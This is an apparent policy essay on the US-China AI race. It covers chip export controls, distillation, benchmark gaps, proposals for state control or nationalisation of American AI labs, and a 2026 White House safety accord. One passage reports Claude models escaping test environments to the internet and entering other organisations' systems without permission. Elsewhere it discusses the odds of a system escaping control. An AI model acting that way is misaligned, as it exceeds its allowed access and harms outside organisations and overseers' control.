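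*"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) offers the most useful way to sort those methods. It separates what China produces with its own compute, talent and data from what it derives from the United States, for instance through smuggled chips, distillation and espionage. It then considers what would happen if American companies slowed down to work on safety. China would catch up during the slowdown if most of its progress were homegrown, but its progress would slow as well if much of it came from copying. The same distinction matters for the New '90s, because an American government that kept its best models to itself would cut off part of what China derives from the United States.

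Making its own chips is China's most important homegrown way around the export controls, but so far it makes relatively few. A US Commerce official told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year, when Nvidia was selling millions. Without EUV machines, Chinese factories have to print fine patterns in several passes, which is slower and ruins more chips. Yu Xiaohui, the former head of a Chinese government research academy, told China Daily (*China narrowing AI gap with US*, 2026) that Chinese chips often run on different software systems, so developers waste time adapting their models to each.

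However, the food-delivery company Meituan trained a model, LongCat 2.0, entirely on Chinese chips and released it in June 2026. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) reports that by the end of that month it was among the three most popular models on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers choose among models from many companies.

Smuggling adds to the supply. Stewart cites trade data suggesting that $3 billion worth of chips reached China illegally through Malaysia. At about $30,000 each, that would be 100,000 chips, half of Huawei's estimated output for 2025. Renting chips was easier than smuggling them and was mostly legal until November 2026.

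Chinese companies also get more out of the chips they have. On 23 November 2026 Z.AI, also known as Zhipu, released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up its weights. Z.AI says a new design lets it match models with two to three trillion. In *Faced with less compute and fewer tokens, Chinese AI labs are tightening* (Osmonbekov, 2026), American analysts offer this efficiency as an alternative to the charge of copying. Efficiency alone is unlikely to close the gap, because an American company that learns of a better method can apply it to far more chips.

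Many Chinese developers publish their models' weights, so each can build on the others' work. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have been an average of four months behind the best closed ones. Most of the leading open models are Chinese. This is a serious problem for a scenario in which Washington decides who may use AGI. As long as the pattern lasts, a country that the United States refuses to supply can download a model a few months behind the best closed ones, and nobody can take it back.

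Theft would be the fastest route. A three-trillion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter takes up three terabytes and fits on a portable drive. RAND's 2024 study *Securing AI Model Weights* concluded that protecting weights from the most capable states would take much stronger security than the industry then had, and probably the government's help. Export law now offers little protection either. Morrison Foerster notes that the November rule abolished the legal category that the diffusion rule had created for model weights. That category would have covered legal transfers, such as a company moving its model to a foreign data centre, but would not have prevented hacking.

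### The crackdown on distillation

Worked solutions to hard problems are especially valuable to a company that distils a stronger model, because they give it the results of the leading developer's experiments without the cost of running them. Anthropic claimed in February 2026 that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models.

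Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) describes a review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job advertisements and government documents that found increasingly sophisticated uses of American models' output. Reuters points out that distillation, or training one model on another's output, is not illegal and is common in other countries. But distillation weakens chip controls, because a Chinese developer that trains on an American model's answers benefits from the chips used to train that model.

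In July 2026, Anthropic blamed unauthorised distillation for China's rapid progress and called for tighter export controls (Seth, 2026, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*). American officials raised the possibility of sanctions, and by September federal agencies had accused six Chinese companies of training on American models. OpenAI and Anthropic also made distillation harder. AI companies can do this by checking who their customers are, blocking accounts that ask questions in bulk and hiding a model's intermediate reasoning.

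Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, so its account of their success should be treated with some caution. What has happened to those companies since is better evidence. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a Reuters story in The Business Times, reports that Z.AI missed its November release date for GLM-5.5, a model with about three trillion parameters. A person familiar with the project blamed the delay partly on increasingly effective safeguards against distillation, and said the new computing rule could push the release into 2027. One anonymous source is weak evidence, but someone close to Z.AI has no obvious reason to exaggerate the company's dependence on American models.

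No company can stop distillation completely while it sells its model to the public, since a legitimate customer can pass on the model's answers. The New '90s government could reduce distillation further by restricting who can buy access, but American companies would lose revenue.

### Measuring the gap

Two organisations measure the lag in months. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested DeepSeek V4 on nine benchmarks, or standard sets of tasks, in cybersecurity, software engineering, science, mathematics and abstract reasoning. Two of the nine were not public, which made it harder for a developer to train for them. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single index. The Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 signals a new phase in the U.S.-China AI rivalry* also reports DeepSeek's own estimate from its technical paper.

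The percentages in headlines come from other sources. Bloomberg Intelligence, the research arm of the financial-data company, produced the widely reported series for 2026. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) gives Bloomberg's figures up to June, and China Daily gives the later figure, which followed DeepSeek's release of V4.1 Flash in September. Stanford University's AI Index supplies a separate percentage, which Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance, report finds* (2026) reports.

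| Period | Estimated American lead | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 to 2025 | 7 months on average, between 4 and 14 | Epoch AI |
| Mid-2025 to mid-2026 | 10 to 15% on average | Bloomberg Intelligence |
| March 2026 | 2.7% | Stanford AI Index |
| April 2026 | 8 months | CAISI, on DeepSeek V4 |
| April 2026 | 3 to 6 months | DeepSeek, on the same model |
| May, June and September 2026 | 9%, 6% and about 3% | Bloomberg Intelligence |

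Stanford found a gap of 2.7 per cent in March and Bloomberg Intelligence found one of 9 per cent two months later, evidently because they measure different things. Stanford's 2025 edition based its comparison on ratings from a website where people choose the better of two answers. If the 2026 figure has the same basis, a 2.7 per cent lead on a rating of about 1,500 is 40 points, which means that people prefer the American model's answer about 56 per cent of the time. Such ratings measure how pleasant or useful an answer seems to an ordinary user, and are weak evidence of how models compare on work that only the best can do. ChinaTechNews does not explain how Bloomberg Intelligence calculates its gap, but mentions LiveBench, a public ranking of models' scores on a range of tests.

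CAISI's method shows why test scores can make a large gap look small. It treats the models as students and the tasks as exam questions. The chance that a model solves a task depends on the difference between the model's ability, θ, and the task's difficulty, δ:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

Converted to a chess-like scale, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 scored 800. A difference of 460 points means that GPT-5.5's odds of solving any given task are about 14 times as high. How much this affects the score depends on how hard the task is:

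| Chance that DeepSeek V4 solves a task | Chance that GPT-5.5 solves it | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 93% | 43 points |
| 80% | 98% | 18 points |
| 97% | 99.8% | 3 points |

All three rows describe the same difference in ability. CAISI's actual results roughly follow this pattern. On an unpublished test of translating software into another programming language, GPT-5.5 scored 78 per cent and DeepSeek V4 scored 44. On one mathematics competition the scores were 100 and 97, and on another both models scored 96. An average that includes many easy tests will therefore show a small gap, and the gap will shrink as both countries' models approach full marks, even if the difference in ability stays the same.

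Lags in months can mislead too, because they depend on how fast the leading models are improving. At the end of 2025, the best American model in Epoch AI's index scored 154.0 and the best Chinese model scored 145.3. Epoch AI found that the frontier had been rising by 14 points a year, so the 8.7-point gap equalled about seven and a half months of progress. In 2026, the average gap between open and closed models was almost the same, at 8 points, but Epoch AI estimated the lag at only four months, which implies that the frontier was rising by 24 points a year. Open models are an imperfect stand-in for Chinese ones, but part of China's apparent catch-up may reflect faster progress at the frontier.

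CAISI and DeepSeek disagree mostly because they used different tests. On the benchmarks in DeepSeek's report, V4 was about level with American models released two months earlier. On CAISI's wider set, it was closest to GPT-5, which was then eight months old. CAISI committed to its tests before it saw the results, so its estimate is more reliable, although CAISI is part of a government with a stake in the answer.

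Estimates of the gap shrank further in July 2026, when Moonshot released Kimi K3. Chow (2026) wrote in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* that the American lead, which some experts had put at three years or more in 2022, had seemingly shrunk from months to weeks. According to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026), Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published, and beat the stronger Claude Fable 5 on 12.

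Government evaluators soon found a much wider gap in hacking. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the best American models reached between 28 and 29. In a test on 41 flaws in the software that powers the Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target, whereas the best models did so for about 20. This gap matters more to the scenario than average scores on school-style exams, because offence-dominant capabilities such as cyberattack lead Washington to restrict access in the New '90s. But Kimi K3 completed the network attack once in ten attempts, its safeguards did not stop it from trying, and Moonshot planned to release the weights.

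By the autumn, estimates of the American lead varied widely. Zhang Yaqin, a dean at Tsinghua University, told China Daily that the gap had narrowed to two or three months. Western experts in September put it at about six months, and the China specialist Samm Sacks called the American lead "narrow and fragile" in *As the world debates the risks of AI, China closes the technology gap* (Chan and Castillo, 2026). In late November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind. That was a prediction about the effect of the new restrictions, so it does not contradict the lower figures from before them.

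These comparisons use models that companies have released or announced. American laboratories also have stronger models that they haven't made public, and Chinese laboratories may too. If the most capable American systems stayed inside a few guarded laboratories, as in the New '90s, outsiders would find it much harder to estimate the lag, and the Chinese government might overestimate or underestimate it.

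### Building models and using them

A country can trail in building AI models and still benefit from them. Caixin Global's summary of the AI Index lists 50 notable models for the United States and 30 for China, along with $285.9 billion in American private AI investment, but says China leads in research publications and robots. According to the International Federation of Robotics, Chinese factories installed about 295,000 industrial robots in 2024, more than half the world's total, while American factories installed about 34,000.

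Most of those machines repeat programmed movements and have little to do with AGI. Robots designed for unfamiliar places still perform poorly everywhere, and the AI Index puts their success rate on real-world tasks at 12 per cent. But China has the suppliers, engineers and factories to build better robots in large numbers once someone has written the software. If AGI's economic benefits come mainly through physical production, a country with a year-old model and the world's largest manufacturing sector could gain more than one with the latest model and few factories.

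Chinese companies also aim at a different market. *Are the US' AI models better than China's?* (Wu, 2026) argues that they are competing through cheap models that are good enough for mass adoption. Developers seem to like these models. In the 30 days to early October 2026, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash processed about 85 trillion tokens (fragments of text) on OpenRouter, more than any other model there. But OpenRouter attracts developers who shop around on price, so its rankings overstate the Chinese share of all AI use. The rankings are also weak evidence of whether Chinese firms are becoming more productive.

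Export controls could eventually limit China's use of AGI more than its ability to develop it. A company trains a model once but has to run it for every customer, and a country that relied on AGI for much of its work would need huge amounts of compute. This could explain why, in the scenario, China is further behind in using AGI than in creating it. China might obtain enough chips for one large training run but not enough to serve the resulting model to a billion people. To have this effect, the controls would have to stay in place for years after AGI arrived, despite opposition from Chinese companies and many foreign suppliers.

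### Do the controls preserve the lead or build a rival?

Supporters of the controls can cite Chinese companies and researchers. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. Tang Jie, a computer scientist at Tsinghua University, told China Daily that China still had to catch up in high-end chips and in the basic design of AI systems. According to the Business Times, Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access* describes companies under pressure from losing American chips and models at the same time.

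Moonshot's forecast would matter a great deal if it applied to the whole country. If a new Chinese model were eight months behind at release, as CAISI found for DeepSeek V4, and China released nothing better for six months, the lag would grow to 14 months. After a year it would reach 20. With yearly releases, China would spend much of its time more than a year behind, as the New '90s scenario requires. But Gul counts dozens of Chinese developers with competitive models, compared with three companies at the American frontier, and the Chinese developers' overlapping release schedules keep the national lag well below these figures. Unlike a failure at one company, however, the new rule affects many Chinese developers at once.

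Critics reply that Chinese models' lag behind American ones has shrunk under the controls, from as much as three years to several months. This is weaker evidence against the controls than it seems, because nobody knows how small the lag would be if Chinese companies had been free to buy the chips they wanted. For most of the period, they could buy weakened chips, rent strong ones and train on the outputs of American models, so the controls have not been properly tested with the main alternatives closed.

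The critics' better argument is that export controls give Chinese companies an incentive to build up domestic alternatives. A Chinese company that cannot buy from Nvidia has to buy from Huawei, and its money pays for better Huawei chips. Its engineers learn to write software for Chinese hardware, which makes switching easier for others. LongCat 2.0 is an early example. Press reports in December 2025 described a Chinese prototype EUV machine that had yet to make a working chip. If it succeeds, the most important bottleneck in the embargo will disappear.

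The controls gave Chinese chipmakers more customers and more urgency, but China had wanted its own chip industry long before they began in 2022. It set up a large state investment fund for semiconductors in 2014, and in 2025 its officials discouraged companies from buying Nvidia's H20 after Washington had allowed the sales. Selling China more chips would therefore probably not have persuaded Beijing to keep relying on American ones.

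Both sides can be right, because the United States benefits most from the delay while Chinese chipmakers are still learning, and the main drawback comes later, when they no longer need foreign suppliers. The delay could cover the decisive period if AGI is two or three years away, but if it is fifteen years away, the United States may have used up its influence over China's chip supply before AGI arrives. Repeatedly blocking sales and then allowing them again is hard to defend on either timeline, since it supplies Chinese companies with chips while giving them a reason to find another source.

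## Government control of American AI development

Export controls limit what Chinese companies can build. For the New '90s scenario to happen, the US government would also have to control what American companies build and who can use it. In December 2026 it has little such control. The companies decide when to start and stop training a model, when to release it, and to whom.

To fit the scenario, the government needs the power to stop a training run and to decide who receives the finished model. These powers are a better test of control than money or ownership, because a government can pay for data centres, buy models for its own agencies and hold shares in AI companies and still have no say over the next training run.

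### Plans for a national project

The best-known prediction of state control comes from *IV. The Project*, a chapter of the essay series *Situational Awareness*, which former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner published in June 2024. He expected AI to frighten the US government into action around 2026 or 2027, as suddenly as Covid-19 did in March 2020. He predicted that by 2027 or 2028, a few hundred leading researchers would move to a secure site, Congress would provide trillions of dollars for chips and power, and the leading laboratories would merge more or less voluntarily.

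Aschenbrenner gives three main reasons for government control. A startup cannot defend itself against the full effort of Chinese intelligence, so leaving a model with a private laboratory would amount to giving it to China. Superintelligence would be the most powerful weapon in existence, and democracies do not leave such weapons to chief executives. Competing companies would struggle to use part of their lead for safety work. He imagines officials deciding whether to delay a training run by three months because alignment test results are ambiguous, just as they learn that China has stolen the weights. He thinks ordinary regulation is too slow for such decisions.

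He presents this as a forecast more than a recommendation, and he doubts that the government would do the job well. The government took more than two years to turn Einstein's 1939 letter about atomic bombs into a full-scale programme. He also wants Congress involved this time, and suggests that the Senate confirm the project's leaders.

By May 2026, the political part of Aschenbrenner's forecast had not come true. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach (2026) found that most of the technology and infrastructure predictions he checked were on track, but that no laboratories had merged, Congress had not provided trillions of dollars and no coalition of democracies had formed. Some of Aschenbrenner's deadlines run to 2028 or later, so he could still be right. However, he expected frightening AI capabilities to prompt the government to step in, and those capabilities have arrived without a national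 project.

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI and acquire it. This was the first of 32 recommendations in its *2024 Report to Congress*, which all twelve commissioners voted for. The commission asked Congress to let the government sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and to give AI equipment a "DX rating", the highest priority in the system that decides which orders American suppliers must fill first. According to *U.S. Government Commission Pushes Manhattan Project-Style AI Initiative* (Martina and Tong, 2024), the commission stressed public-private partnerships but gave no specific investment strategies.

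Despite its name, this programme would not centralise much. The contracts would go to several companies, which could keep competing and would still own what they built. The recommendation also does not cover safety or who may use AGI once it exists. The programme would speed up American AI development, whereas the government in the New '90s scenario mainly needs the power to restrict it.

The case for a restrictive project rests largely on the threat of espionage. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) claims that the Chinese Communist Party has almost certainly penetrated every leading American laboratory. Outsiders cannot verify this claim, but it is consistent with RAND's earlier finding that the industry's security could not stop the most capable states. *America's Superintelligence Project* also warns that a national project would be hard to set up and secure.

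*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) assumes a government-run project and proposes ways to make it less dangerous. Its priorities include constantly checking whether the project is on course to control systems smarter than people, and keeping the option of turning away from rapid development if it is not. The second priority would be very hard to follow in a project that Congress had created to win a race, because its budget, staff and political support would all depend on going fast.

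### What control could look like

Aschenbrenner expects the government to work with AI laboratories much as the Pentagon works with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, rather than send soldiers to take over the laboratories. The arrangement might be a joint venture of AI laboratories, cloud companies and the government. He notes that this would give private companies an unusually large role in a weapon of mass destruction, since American companies make parts for nuclear weapons but are not allowed to possess a finished one.

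There are many steps between the present arrangement and public ownership:

| Form of control | What the government gains | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary commitments | Promises of audits and internal controls | Six companies have signed |
| Contracts | Terms for the models it buys | In use |
| Security and export rules | Minimum protection for weights, a veto over some foreign customers | Strict for chips, weak for weights |
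| Defense Production Act | First claim on chips and other goods | Threatened against one AI company |
| Licensing | A veto over large training runs or releases | No federal law |
| Shares in the companies | Profits, and votes in proportion to the stake | Early talks |
| Joint venture | A say in what the merged laboratories train and release | Proposal only |
| Nationalisation | All of these decisions | Proposal only |

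A licensing law that required federal approval for the largest training runs and for each model release would give the government both powers the scenario requires, while leaving the companies private and separate.

The Defense Production Act of 1950 gives the president only limited power over AI companies. It lets the president require companies to accept government orders and fill them before others, which could bring chips to a favoured project within weeks. It is much less clear that the president could use it to stop a company from training a model. In 1952, the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills without authority from Congress, and the Act's original power to requisition property lapsed in 1953. Full nationalisation would almost certainly need a new law.

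Early in 2026, during a contract dispute with Anthropic over limits on the military use of its models, Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth warned that he could invoke the Act. He wanted his own department to get more use out of a model, not to keep a dangerous model away from others. A government that is quick to demand access for itself may still be slow to restrict access for others.

Company leaders have discussed the possibility of a government takeover. Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI* quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, as saying in early 2026 that "it might be better if building AGI were a government project". The head of the defence contractor Palantir warned that Silicon Valley would bring nationalisation on itself if it both took away white-collar jobs and fell out with the military.

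### One project or several

*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (Forethought, 2024) compares the two arrangements and concludes that centralising Western development would probably do more harm than good, but that the question is too uncertain for anyone to be confident either way. It considers centralisation within the leading state or a small group of allies.

Merging the companies' AI projects could either reduce or increase the risk of theft, which weakens what first looks like the best argument for merging. A single project would have fewer security systems that can fail, and the government would give it the best protection available. But it would also be the most attractive target in the world, and foreign spies might start earlier and try harder. If it grew larger than the separate companies combined, it would have more staff and buildings to protect than they do. It would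 also hold everyone's best methods, so one successful theft could take them all.

The government could instead guard several laboratories, or set strict standards and make the companies pay. Forethought sees no reason in principle why either approach would fail, though it says it has no special expertise in security. Aschenbrenner thinks a company could not reach the necessary level of security without extensive help from the intelligence agencies, including constant monitoring of researchers. Both support a large role for the state in security, but neither shows that good security requires a merger.

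Pooling the companies' chips would speed up a single project, but only once. If four equal companies put all their chips into one training run, it would have four times as much compute as any of them could manage alone. At the recent growth rate of effective compute, about tenfold a year, a fourfold increase is worth roughly seven months of progress. The project could then lose that gain through bureaucracy, fewer competing ideas, or Chinese efforts to slow it down. China might also merge its own laboratories in response, and Forethought thinks China might do so more efficiently.

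A longer American lead could make development safer, because the leader would have time to pause when it reached human-level AI. This is why some people who worry about accidents want the United States to speed up now. The plan works only if the project is willing to pause. Forethought points out that a project founded to beat China would have trouble explaining to its political supporters why it had stopped.

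Merging the companies would remove the commercial race between them, and with it some of the pressure to cut corners. It would also mean fewer separate attempts to build AGI. If each of four projects had an independent 5 per cent chance of building a system that escaped control, the chance that at least one did so would be about 19 per cent. A single project as careful as each of the four would keep the risk at about 5 per cent, but one sloppy enough to have a 19 per cent chance of failure would be no safer than the four together. The projects' risks are also unlikely to be independent, since the companies train their models in similar ways and would probably miss the same problems.

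Rivalry can also improve safety. Companies examine one another's models, publish safety research to look responsible, and compete for customers who care about reliability. Forethought thinks regulation could deal with much of the harmful racing that remains. Aschenbrenner doubts that regulation can move fast enough, which is a good objection, at least for a year when the facts change every week. But a government that can't regulate four companies quickly enough may also be too slow to run one itself.

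Forethought's main objection to a single project is that it would concentrate power. When there are several projects, each has competitors who understand the technology well enough to expose misconduct and who have a reason to sell good AI to the public cheaply. A single project would have no such competitors, and it would be closer to the White House, which increases the danger that a few people use it to take control of the country. Designers could limit the project to initial training and safety testing, and require it to supply its models to many private companies that would adapt and sell them. Forethought likes this idea but doubts that the limits would last, because a rule requiring a monopoly to sell its best products can be repealed, and there would be no competition to force it to keep selling them.

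In reply to the worry about power, Aschenbrenner argues that the American military has long been able to seize the country, but that courts, elections and officers who refuse illegal orders have prevented it. He trusts those institutions more than the boards of AI companies. This is a persuasive case against leaving superintelligence to chief executives, but a weaker one for a single project, because Congress and the courts could also supervise several companies, and would learn more if those companies had reason to report on one another.

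Many people who dislike the idea of a merger still consider it inevitable because training costs keep rising. Forethought answers that high costs lead to fewer projects, but not necessarily to just one. If AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train, two companies can each pay for it and share the market. Automated research might still let one company pull far ahead of the others. To prevent this, Forethought suggests requiring the leader to sell competitors the weights of any model trained with a tenth of the effective compute of its best. If effective compute kept growing at recent rates, the leader would stay about a year ahead. If automated research made it grow tenfold every month, the lead would shrink to a month, so the rule would be strictest when it was most needed. But the rule would also give China more places from which to steal the weights of very capable models.

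Whether people favour one project or several depends heavily on which danger they think is greatest, and the estimates behind these judgements are all uncertain. Forethought puts the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10 per cent, and says that a higher estimate, or proof that several companies cannot be secured, could change its conclusion. Someone who thinks a stolen model could end civilisation will accept a lot of concentrated power to prevent the theft.

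### How officials might decide

RAND has tested how people with relevant experience respond when the choice becomes urgent. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of an exercise called Two Moonshots. The players acted as the National Security Council's Principals Committee, the senior officials who advise the president on security, as in RAND's other exercises of this kind. Someone playing the National Security Advisor led the discussion.

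The exercise had two turns. In the first, American intelligence reported that the Chinese leadership had decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within twelve months. In the second, a leading American company said its system had passed a threshold that it considered AGI, and asked the government for direct support. The players discussed options that their staffs had prepared, then recommended a course of action to the president.

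Rich Girven of RAND describes the participants in the wider series as policymakers, researchers, technologists and industry leaders. The series had run nine scenarios a total of 52 times, in two-hour sessions, for more than 1,400 player-hours. That comes to 13 or 14 players a session, so about 80 people probably took part in Two Moonshots.

Players' recommendations depended on whether they thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage. Players who expected such an advantage wanted a more aggressive response, fast enough that the government would have to bypass its usual procedures. They were also more willing to consider measures that would help American developers but make relations with China less stable. Players who worried more about safety recommended steps towards an understanding with Beijing, even if the United States gave up part of its lead.

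This suggests that the New '90s could begin with officials centralising development because they believe in a first-mover advantage, before anyone has shown that it exists. The players recognised this problem and wanted the government to be able to assess quickly whether a lead would last. They also saw that they had to judge technical claims from two interested parties, a rival government and a company asking for money.

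The exercise cannot show that the belief caused the recommendation. People who already favour a hard line on China may find a first-mover advantage easier to believe in, and the scenario opened with a Chinese crash programme, which pushes players to think about a race. Even so, the players' common suggestions were fairly modest. When a company said it had AGI, many thought first about how to help it. They often proposed investment, looser energy rules and access to government data, including classified data, and they stressed the need for a framework for working with the companies.

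### Claude Mythos and the case for restriction

In the scenario, the US government takes control because AI helps attackers more than defenders. The closest real test of that premise came in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not release it to the public because its hacking ability had increased sharply. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, the company gave selected organisations access so that they could find and fix flaws in their own software. On 9 June it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

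Anthropic had thus done on its own much of what the government does in the New '90s scenario. It judged a model too dangerous to release widely, chose who could use it, and later opened access under conditions. The restriction lasted about two months and applied only to Anthropic, so a competitor could have released an equally capable model during that time.

Such a delay gives defenders a head start. With open-weight models about four months behind, software companies could expect roughly that long before anyone could download a similar model, and perhaps longer for one as good at hacking, where Kimi K3 was further behind. A longer lag would give defenders more time, which would be valuable even if Washington never used the lag to dominate anyone.

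Whether AI favours attackers in software depends on which part of the work it speeds up. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), Epoch AI found a real jump in Mythos' ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but an unclear practical gain in finding them. That combination is bad for defenders in the short run, because many organisations take weeks or months to install updates, and an AI can quickly turn a known flaw into a working attack before they do.

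Better tools for finding flaws could have the opposite effect. Suppose a program has 20 exploitable flaws, and its developer's AI has a 90 per cent chance of finding and fixing each one. An attacker with an equally good AI that searches independently has about an 85 per cent chance of finding at least one flaw that the developer missed. If both tools improve to 99 per cent, the attacker's chance falls to about 18 per cent, because the developer leaves very few flaws to find. Real tools tend to find the same flaws, which helps the developer further, as long as the developer searches first and users install the fixes.

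Formal verification is a mathematical proof, checked by a computer, that a program has some property for every input the proof covers, whereas ordinary testing tries only some inputs. It used to take a great deal of labour. Verifying seL4, the core of a small operating system, took 20 person-years, according to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026). In October 2026 Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, in some cases after fixing bugs it found.

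No attacker, however intelligent, can find a flaw that a correct proof has ruled out, so this kind of defence does not weaken as AI improves. But each proof covers only what it states. One of the October proofs, for example, shows that test programs built from a particular library cannot crash with a memory error, provided they run as a single thread and the input stays below a set size. Attackers can still steal a password, trick an employee or attack unverified code, and 123 libraries are a tiny part of the world's software.

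The evidence suggests that attackers may have an advantage for some years while old code remains in use, and that defenders could gain one later. That would justify delays like Anthropic's, and perhaps a law requiring them. But a temporary advantage for attackers is a poor reason for permanent state control, since restricting the best models also keeps them from the people who have to repair the old code. The New '90s government has a better argument for control in biology, because vulnerabilities in the human body can't be patched the way software can.

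### The White House accord

When the White House did act in 2026, it chose a much lighter approach. On 29 September, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI (named as SpaceX in later statements) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI. The accord followed a run of accidents. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Anthropic had disclosed four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without permission. OpenAI and Meta had also disclosed incidents.

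The accord describes four layers of supervision for companies that train and deploy the most advanced models. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, an internal team checks those controls, an outside auditor assesses them, and an independent committee of the company's board oversees the other three layers. The government has no role in any layer. An audit that found serious problems would go to the company's own directors and would not give any official the power to stop a training run or a release.

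Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*, reports that the vice president praised cooperation with the companies as an alternative to regulating them. The accord mentions that laws might eventually follow. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, notes that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as the companies accepting responsibility for safety.

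The government has since added some organisation. Its AI task force adopted a charter in October (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*) and met the six companies on 3 December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, lists the dates they agreed. By 31 December, each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum standards for those controls in place and will aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

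These commitments are more specific than September's. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* adds that the controls are meant to stop models from entering computer systems "in unexpected ways", a direct response to the year's accidents. But the companies will set the standards and choose the auditors. Microsoft and Amazon, which own a large share of the country's data centres, did not sign.

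The Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, chairs the task force, so the government treats AI at least partly as a security matter. If a serious attack made officials want more control, they could work through the task force, which already meets with the companies and has contacts there. That could bring about the New '90s scenario sooner, although the accord doesn't commit anyone to pursuing it.

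### Who should own the companies?

The debate about nationalisation intensified in 2026, but much of it concerned money. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed that the public own half of each large AI company. Officials in the Trump administration held early talks about taking shares or part of the profits. Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism Wants To Nationalize* (2026) mocked Republicans for considering this, citing a reported proposal for a 5 per cent stake in OpenAI. Sacks opposed both his own side's idea and Sanders' proposal, which he called a "stupidity tax" (Ma, 2026, *Former AI czar calls Sanders' proposal for government equity a 'stupidity tax'*).

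A 5 per cent stake would earn the Treasury some income but give it almost no influence over what OpenAI trains. Owning half the shares could give the government real control, but only if the shares carried votes and the government was prepared to use them against its own financial interest. A government that depends on AI profits may be less willing to halt a profitable model than one that has no stake.

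In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), the journalist Spencer Ackerman argues that the government should seize the companies outright. He regards AI as a weapon of mass destruction in the hands of a few untrustworthy billionaires, and points to researchers who continue their work even though they think it may kill everyone. He also attacks a bill, supported by Anthropic, under which regulators would block a model that risked killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing $1 billion of damage. Ackerman reads this as permission to cause any harm below the threshold. That is unfair, because a threshold for banning a product does not make smaller harms legal, but he is right that Anthropic helped draft the limits on its own conduct.

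After readers took his column for a call to bail the companies out, Ackerman published a longer version, *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026). He proposes using the Defense Production Act to confiscate the companies without compensating their owners, whereas France paid heavily for the firms it nationalised in the 1980s. He calls this a question of sovereignty.

Buying Anthropic and OpenAI would cost the federal government more than $3 trillion, a little under half of what it spends in a year. Anthropic was worth roughly $1.75 trillion after its first day on the stock market in November, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026), and Basu reports that OpenAI was looking for investment at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. The government could not avoid this cost by seizing the companies, because the Constitution requires just compensation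 when the government takes private property, and the Defense Production Act does not remove that requirement.

Bruce Schneier, a security expert, and Nathan Sanders make a more cautious proposal in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026). They argue that OpenAI and Anthropic began by promising to serve humanity and then gave in to ordinary commercial incentives. They would have the state nationalize the companies if investors abandoned them, when the price would also be far lower. Anthropic, at least, does not meet this condition for now, because its share sale in November succeeded.

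In *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, opposes every form of AI nationalisation, whether "hard" (government ownership) or "soft" (such as shares and profit-sharing). He thinks both replace market competition with political decisions. He argues that nobody knows in advance which ideas will work, and that competing firms find out by trying them. Officials who co-owned AI companies would have to choose which firms and technical approaches deserved support. He also fears for free speech. He prefers broad taxes and general regulation to deal with AI's harms.

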